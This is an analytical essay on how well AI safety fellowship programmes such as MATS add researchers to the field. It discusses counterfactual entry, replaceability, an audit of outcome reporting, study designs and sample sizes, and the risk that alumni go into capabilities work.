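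These counts don't show which programme people did first. Of the 84 people Clay listed under ERA, 17 went on to another fellowship and only eight had done one before, so many of the 13 who did both ERA and GovAI probably did ERA first. One reader who had applied to several programmes saw MATS and GovAI as more senior than ERA and Pivotal, or as requiring more knowledge of the field. Pivotal's figures fit this less clearly, since 10 of its 67 alumni did another fellowship afterwards and eight had done one before.

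The data are rough. For example, only four of the 12 IAPS profiles include another fellowship, yet Clay found nine links between IAPS and GovAI, so at least five of the linked people must be listed in his data under another programme. The percentages for each fellowship therefore miss some of the movement that the links capture.

Astra's strategy stream lists MATS alumni as suitable junior applicants, and ERA and Pivotal as useful preparation for mid-career applicants. A researcher could do a part-time SPAR project, then MATS, a six-month extension and Astra before getting a permanent job. The last three stages could cost about $250,000, based on $40,800 for an additional MATS fellow and the maximum stipends and computing budgets for the extension and Astra. Most people will use far fewer of these programmes, and some will need as much time as possible to change fields.

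Someone who went through SPAR, MATS and Astra before joining METR could also appear in the placement figures of all three, so adding those figures together would overstate how many people had entered the field. Kairos is testing a shared database, Talent Commons, with several organisations that train or recruit people for AI safety. It is mainly meant to help employers find candidates, but it could also show which programmes each person attended and in what order. Participants will be able to see their own records and opt out.

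## Would alumni have entered the field anyway?

MATS, Astra and LASR Labs all report that 80 per cent or more of their alumni went on to work in AI safety. Those figures don't show how many would have done so without a fellowship. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited 17 of the field's training programmes to see whether any had tried to find out. The 17 included these three, SPAR, ERA, PIBBSS, BlueDot, ARENA and the Anthropic Fellows Program.

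| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline result | 2 |

Programmes with more money tended to disclose less. BlueDot, which had raised $35 million, reported that 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define these roles or say how many graduates it had counted. The Talos Fellowship gave exact numbers, 58 of 83 alumni, but only in an appeal for donations.

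Thomas-Walters made allowances for programmes that are small, busy and have no evaluation staff. She also noted that they all score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so each already has a comparison group it has never used. ML4Good, a training programme outside the audit, responded by publishing an assessment it had used only to apply for funding. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and ML4Good said it would try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

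The audit puts a MATS cohort at 60 fellows and questions whether a programme of that size could run a convincing study alone. MATS had 60 fellows in summer 2023, but its *Summer 2025* reports 98 for that summer, and its *Summer 2026* gives a planned cohort of 120. MATS is therefore much better placed to run such a study than the audit suggests.

### Entry and replacement

A placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have hired someone equally good. Suppose that *a* is the chance that an alumnus would have found similar work without the fellowship, and *r* is the value of the work that the employer's next choice would have done, as a share of the alumnus's. Each placement then adds

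(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

of one alumnus's work. If 80 per cent of fellows find jobs, *a* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.7, each fellow adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12 of a researcher. At the rough average of $59,000 per fellow, the funder pays about $74,000 for each placement but nearly $500,000 for each researcher added. If the employer would have left the post empty, *r* is zero and the cost of an added researcher falls to about $148,000. Only the 80 per cent comes from MATS, and the values of *a* and *r* are invented.

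The formula doesn't account for the possibility that training improves the work of people who would have entered the field anyway, or that a rejected candidate takes another job in AI safety. It also doesn't account for alumni who start organisations. They don't take a job from anyone, though they compete with others for grants and staff.

There is almost no evidence about *r*, because estimating it means asking employers. The closest evidence Thomas-Walters found came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate. 80,000 Hours made those introductions, but the employers may have had other candidates who were just as good.

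### What fellows say they would have done

Evidence about *a* comes mostly from participants. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows how they might otherwise have spent the winter, and let them give several answers. The most common answer, at 24 per cent, was independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 per cent chose the same work with a mentor. Some might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment (21 per cent) or taken classes (13 per cent). Between 24 and 37 per cent therefore thought they might have done alignment research that winter anyway. The question covered only one season, so the answers are weak evidence of where the others would have been two years later.

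In summer 2023, MATS asked fellows how much their technical skills had improved compared with the summer they would otherwise have had. The average answer was 7.2 out of 10. Few people can estimate what they would have learned without the programme, and fellows who have just finished something so intense have reason to rate it generously.

MATS reported that 78 per cent of respondents to the 2024 alumni survey thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak answer, and the combined figure does not show how many respondents chose "probably".

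About a third of alumni have also told MATS that they would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field on their own, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects participants. She is right that they would probably have kept trying. But people willing to work unpaid for three months must expect something they can't easily get elsewhere, such as a mentor, so their answer is also evidence that the programme is useful to them.

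Some of the accounts Bergal collected describe people who would have entered the field anyway, but later. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, said that he would probably have reached AI governance eventually, but that a grant and the GovAI fellowship made him useful much faster. Catherine Brewer, also at Coefficient Giving, guessed that the students she met at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously about six months earlier, which led her to a summer fellowship. Bergal picked Brewer as an example of someone doing valuable work, and asked Hazell for his opinion because he knew a lot about such programmes, so neither account can show what is typical.

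Her 2023 survey, in which 60 per cent of respondents named a programme the funder supported, has a similar weakness. She found respondents partly through organisations that run such programmes, and notes that a survey from the funder may have prompted them to think of its grantees. 80,000 Hours cites the survey to argue that the field would have grown much less without deliberate efforts to build it, but also credits some of the growth to better language models. The survey covers influences from about 2020 to 2022. Many more people have since heard about AI risk from the news, so *a* may have risen.

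### Speed

Kidd replied in the comments on the audit that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and that it does not need to be the only reason anyone gets hired. He argued that the best applicants would take a job at Redwood, METR or the UK AI Security Institute if they could, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a full-time job.

His argument shows that MATS was probably the best option most fellows had when they applied. Many of them might still have found a job in the field six months or a year later. If so, the benefit is the work they did in the meantime, and its value depends on how long human researchers will be useful. Starting six months earlier adds under 2 per cent to a thirty-year career, but 17 per cent to a career that AI cuts to three years. Kidd's position is consistent, because he expects artificial general intelligence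 within a few years. Donors who expect it much later should give far less weight to an earlier start.

There is little evidence that MATS speeds people up. In the 2024 survey, 10 per cent of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. MATS has not reported how much sooner alumni found jobs. Thomas-Walters pointed out that researchers could easily observe the time to a first job and compare it between fellows and rejected applicants. A comparison group is more useful given Kidd's aim, because alumni can hardly know how long they would otherwise have spent looking for a job.

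### Random assignment

A commenter with experience in global health suggested that MATS admit people at random from its best applicants for one round, then follow everyone for several years. Kidd objected that mentors are unpaid volunteers who will work only with people they choose. He added that if MATS gave them weaker fellows, it would waste the time of mentors, its scarcest people, in a period when he thinks every cohort matters. He instead proposed measures including an expert panel to rate fellows' work at the end of the programme and a database of the careers of everyone in AI safety.

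He is right about a lottery that ignores mentors' preferences, but a lottery among candidates whom a mentor rates equally would have a much smaller downside. Streams ranked 189 applicants for summer 2026 and MATS initially made offers to 126, so mentors had listed many people they would have accepted. MATS could ask mentors to mark ties and draw lots only among those candidates. Application data also predict mentors' later ratings poorly, which suggests that mentors would lose little by leaving close choices to chance.

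Another commenter thought MATS could give people who lost the draw a certificate saying they had qualified. That would be kinder, but if employers value MATS partly because it selects well, the certificate would give the comparison group some of the benefit, and the experiment would understate the program's effect.

### Waiting for results

Kidd also said that the programme's most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles, take 6 to 18 months to appear. A new experiment would therefore be a poor source of quick feedback, but past cohorts could still be studied, because those up to winter 2024–25 finished about 18 months ago or more.

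MATS already has much of the data it would need to compare its fellows with rejected applicants. The selection analysis of May 2026 uses application data from the summer 2024 cohort onwards, and MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a record of papers and citations for the five cohorts from winter 2023–24 to winter 2026. That record has 584 entries, more than the number of fellows in those cohorts, so some people may appear more than once. MATS would still have to look up rejected applicants' papers and citations, most of which are public. The funder's general support runs to May 2027, so a study begun now could inform the decision on renewal.

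Thomas-Walters pointed out that applicants gave their details so that MATS could decide whom to admit, not so that it could study their careers. MATS would need their consent or a documented legal justification for such a study, and should remove names before the analysis. She also recommended having someone who does not know who was admitted classify the outcomes, and publishing the outcome measures and the method before anyone sees the data. Otherwise a programme could run the study in private and publish it only if it liked the result.

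### The funder's unpublished studies

Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has made several highly detailed studies of MATS's impact but shared none of them publicly, and he assumes it has done the same for its other large grantees. He first suggested that these internal studies might be better than an independent one, because the funder employs most of the people who understand both grantmaking and AI safety. He later said he would prefer an independent study by a capable team, and would pay for an AI safety equivalent of GiveWell if he did not have a conflict of interest.

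Kidd's reply makes it less likely that the funder has spent $43.6 million without evidence. But outsiders can't tell whether the studies used a comparison group, how they counted people who would have entered the field anyway, or whether any of them reached critical conclusions. The funder is also not neutral about the results, since its staff recommended the grants, some of them mentor MATS fellows, and its capacity-building team has publicly argued that such work is underrated. These are reasons to let other people check the studies, though they don't show that the studies are wrong.

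Evaluating these programmes does require expertise in AI safety. Kidd gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and experts still disagree about its effect on safety. Someone who counted papers and jobs without a view on such questions could easily mistake activity for progress. A good study would also need expertise in measuring a programme's effect. One commenter replied to Kidd that this is a separate skill, and that very few people in AI safety have training in it.

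One commenter asked the funder to publish its analyses of grants above $10 million. This would take staff time, which *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes as scarce. But the general support alone was over $23 million, and editing an existing analysis takes much less work than writing one. According to Thomas-Walters, Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to set and share clearer standards for how grantees track outcomes.

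### Applicants on either side of the cut-off

Thomas-Walters's own proposal was a regression discontinuity design, which economists and sociologists have used to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator. It suits any programme that scores applicants and admits those above a cut-off. Applicants just above the line are nearly the same as those just below it, so a sudden difference in their later careers probably comes from the programme. In its simplest form, the researcher fits

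*Y* = α + τ*D* + β(*S* − *c*) + ε

*Y* is the outcome, such as whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. *S* is the applicant's score, *c* is the cut-off, and *D* is 1 for people above the cut-off and 0 for the rest. The term β(*S* − *c*) accounts for higher-scoring applicants doing better anyway, and ε is everything else that affects the outcome. The jump at the cut-off, τ, estimates the programme's effect.

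The method works only if applicants just above and below the cutoff have nearly the same ability. Thomas-Walters cited a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, made early on and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If experts' judgements change that much, a small difference in ratings between two applicants near the cutoff is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

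Researchers could compare applicants on either side of the offer cut-off in each MATS stream, which falls between the last person to receive an offer and the first on the waitlist. They could line up the streams' ranked lists at that point and combine them. The composite score that mostly decided who reached the streams in summer 2026 does not provide a useful cut-off, because people who only just reached the streams almost never got a place, so most applicants on both sides did not become fellows. Chance partly determines who falls on each side of a stream's offer cut-off, because an offer depends partly on which other streams the applicants preferred. But many lists are short, and a rank gives less information than a score.

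### How many people a study would need

It is simpler to compare everyone who received an offer with everyone on the waitlist. For summer 2026, MATS puts these groups at about 120 and 63 people. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The smallest difference that meets this standard is about

2.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

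where *p* is the share of people who would work in AI safety without the programme, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. If *p* is 50 per cent, the result is 2.8 × 0.078, or about 22 percentage points. MATS would have to raise the share from 50 to 72 per cent for one cohort to show it reliably.

| Comparison | Smallest difference it would reliably detect |
|---|---|
| One cohort, 120 offers and 63 on the waitlist | 22 points |
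| The same, allowing for scores as in a regression discontinuity | 34 points |
| One cohort, adding 330 people whom streams tested or interviewed but did not rank | 15 points |
| Five cohorts, 600 offers and 315 on the waitlist | 10 points |
| Five cohorts, allowing for scores | 15 points |

The regression discontinuity needs more people because score and admission are correlated, which makes their effects harder to separate. If scores follow a bell curve and the top two-thirds get in, the correlation is about 0.77. This multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/(1 − 0.77²), or about 2.5.

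The simple comparison is more sensitive, but it makes MATS look a little better than it is because mentors preferred the people who received offers. Including the 330 applicants whom no stream ranked would make that bias worse, and even an unlimited number of rejected applicants could not bring the figure for one cohort below 13 points, so the waitlisted applicants are the best comparison group MATS has.

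If 80 per cent of people with offers and 70 per cent of those on the waitlist went into AI safety, a study of one cohort would miss the difference about two times in three. Its data would typically be consistent with anything from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 23, and a careless reader might conclude that MATS has no effect. A study of five cohorts would detect the difference about nine times in ten. MATS won't have five cohorts of this size with 18 months of results until early 2029, so Thomas-Walters's suggestion of pooling data from several programmes makes sense. Using MATS's earlier cohorts would also help.

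In the first round, 108 of the 126 people with offers accepted. Those who declined may have had better options, so the study should count everyone who received an offer. This dilutes the effect, so a 22-point difference would mean an effect of about 25 points for people who attended. Some waitlisted applicants may also have got a place later, which would dilute it further.

Many of the others will have joined another fellowship or applied to MATS again. The study would therefore compare MATS with the next best programme. That is the right comparison for a funder deciding how much to give MATS, but it would understate how useful the fellowships are as a group.

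### When a few fellows matter most

A study of people near the cut-off provides no direct evidence about the strongest fellows. An ML4Good staff member wrote that the organization runs its courses of about 15 people mostly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that it has never seen a participant from the bottom tenth turn out to be among the best. No one on the waitlist is comparable to the top three.

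Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme, so it may make the most difference to those who barely got in. Whether this is right depends on how uneven the impact is. Suppose one fellow in a cohort of 60 produces as much as the other 59 together, and the programme is responsible for 20 per cent of the others' work. If it is responsible for only 5 per cent of the exceptional fellow's work, that person accounts for a fifth of the programme's effect. If it is responsible for half, that person accounts for over 70 per cent, and a study of applicants near the admission cut-off would miss most of the effect.

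Hobbhahn already had a grant for AI safety research before he joined MATS, so he would probably have worked in the field either way. A study that measured only whether people work in AI safety would therefore probably record no effect for him. But he told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed its research plan and found its first staff. Hoogland made a more modest claim about Timaeus. He said its line of research would probably have come into existence anyway, and that MATS probably brought it forward by more than a year.

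Cases like these need a different kind of evidence, such as a careful history of each organisation, based on interviews with co-founders, early funders and rivals about what would have happened otherwise. A founder who is grateful to a programme isn't the best judge of that. A study at the cut-off would be most useful to the funder in deciding whether to pay for 120 places or 100, because that decision affects the people near the cut-off.

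### Whether the field is short of junior researchers

How much *r* matters depends on what the field lacks. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed about three years of posts on hiring and wrote, without explaining the figure, that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows are expected to finish research programmes in 2026. Kairos and Constellation had used the same range a month earlier, when they announced a residency for people who organise projects, so the estimates are probably not independent. Three MATS cohorts of 120 would make up 14 to 18 per cent of the total.

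Kairos and Constellation estimate that the field has a few thousand researchers. If it has 3,000, it would have to grow by 67 to 83 per cent in one year to employ every fellow. Some fellows will return to their degrees or do a second fellowship, and some safety teams are doubling or tripling in size. Even so, many fellows will compete for the same junior posts.

Other evidence suggests that good junior researchers are still hard to find. According to Żurek, many fellowships accept under 3 per cent of applicants, yet several leave places unfilled. She suspects that hurried reviewers reject many promising people, in which case the programmes are partly causing the shortage themselves.

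The hiring managers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 had too few senior people to supervise new staff, so they preferred people who could work alone from the start. They judged candidates mainly by having worked with them or by a trusted colleague's endorsement. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but could not get approval for more posts. Several interviewees expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years.

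If a shortage of supervisors limits hiring, an extra junior researcher usually takes a post another junior researcher would have filled, and *r* is high. A fellow who can already work independently is more valuable, because employers can hire that person without taking up a supervisor's time. Some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell such people from those who do well only under close supervision. Extensions give mentors more time to judge this.

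MATS still turns away many would-be mentors. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and 57 did. This is consistent with the interviews, because someone who can spare an hour or two a week for three months, with a research manager's help, may not be able to manage an employee. MATS makes supervision easier during the fellowship, but fellows still need it afterwards. The shortage of supervisors eases only when alumni start supervising, as some have.

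There are no hard data on vacancies. Thomas-Walters said she had not seen any public test of whether the field is short of people or of places to put them. She suggested collecting how long posts stay open, how often employers advertise them again and how many people apply for each hire. Employers could also record who else reached the final stage each time they hire, and what they would have done without the person they hired. These records would measure *r* almost directly.

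The available figures are impressions or counts of advertisements. Kairos and Constellation reported that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five qualified applicants. They were recruiting for a programme meant to fix that shortage, but if their figures are even roughly right, *r* is much higher for researchers than for people who run programmes. Żurek cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half of the advertised posts at AI companies required information security skills, which few fellowships teach. Job advertisements show which skills employers want, but not how long the posts take to fill.

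Some experienced people outside the field also seem to want to join it. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals making serious efforts to find work in AI safety. A programme that helped them could fill posts that junior researchers can't, and might cost less than training new graduates for years.

Fellowships can also save employers time even when they don't add anyone to the field. A manager who hires a MATS alumnus gets months of evidence about how the person works, from a mentor whose judgement the manager knows. Thomas-Walters accepted this as a real benefit and suggested asking managers what they would otherwise have spent to find the same person.

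### Fellows who go on to make AI more capable

Some critics think MATS could do harm by training people who later help AI companies build more powerful models. MATS replied in 2023 that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the median fellow was a master's or PhD student in a technical subject and only 10 per cent were undergraduates. It also said that it advertised mainly through AI safety groups and job boards, paid much less than an industry internship, and asked applicants difficult questions about AI risk, which should put off people who only want a way into the industry.

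This answer weakens MATS's claim to have brought people into the field. If most applicants already belong to AI safety groups, few will use the programme to get into capabilities work, but many might have gone into safety work without it. Recruiting physicists and engineers who have never considered AI safety would probably add more people who would not otherwise have entered the field, but there would be a greater risk that some leave for capabilities jobs.

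MATS also estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, because safety has more neglected problems and much capabilities work is of little use. On that basis, even if one to five fellows per cohort became capabilities researchers, which MATS thought very unlikely, the harm they did would be much smaller than the good done by the other fellows. In the comments on Bergal's essay, someone writing as part of MATS raised the figure to about 100, but said that 10 would not be crazy. Neither estimate comes with a calculation.

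The same commenter said that MATS alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. If 80 per cent of alumni work on safety, then about 10 per cent work on capabilities. That is far more than the 1.4 per cent in the corrected 2024 survey and about twice Clay's rough estimate of 4.5 per cent for nine fellowships. The ratio comes from career data rather than a survey, so it may be the best of the three estimates. Even at eight to one, the net benefit would be large if one safety researcher offset the harm of only one capabilities researcher.

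Another defence in the same discussion was that 500 recruits to each side would lower the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers from 10:1 to 7:1. But any group of recruits lowers the ratio if its own ratio is below the existing one. A programme that sent nine people into capabilities for every one it sent into safety would therefore lower it too, and few people worried about AI risk would accept such a programme.

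The argument assumes that the balance between the two groups matters more than the speed of AI progress, that researchers in both groups are equally productive, and that safety work does not itself speed up AI. One reader disputed the last assumption, arguing that methods for making today's models reliable help companies build stronger ones and may fail when models become much more capable than people.

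In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd mentions an influential 2022 memo that warned against rapid growth in AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality. Frontier companies then grew two- to threefold a year. The safety field's restraint evidently did not slow them down, which supports his case for growing the field. The companies' growth also means they have plenty of other recruits, so a MATS alumnus who joins a capabilities team today probably replaces someone of similar ability. Replaceability therefore reduces the harm of a capabilities placement as well as the value of a safety placement.

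The effect may have been larger when the field was small. One reader argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew partly out of earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that those efforts may have done more harm than good. Bergal replied that if the movement is blamed for the companies, it should also be credited with the wider concern about catastrophic risks, without which the world would face the same technology less prepared. Another reader preferred to judge each programme by the incentives its alumni end up with, and was wary of programmes that mostly send people to places that reward building more powerful AI. MATS could help others judge this by publishing how many alumni work at each frontier lab and on which teams.
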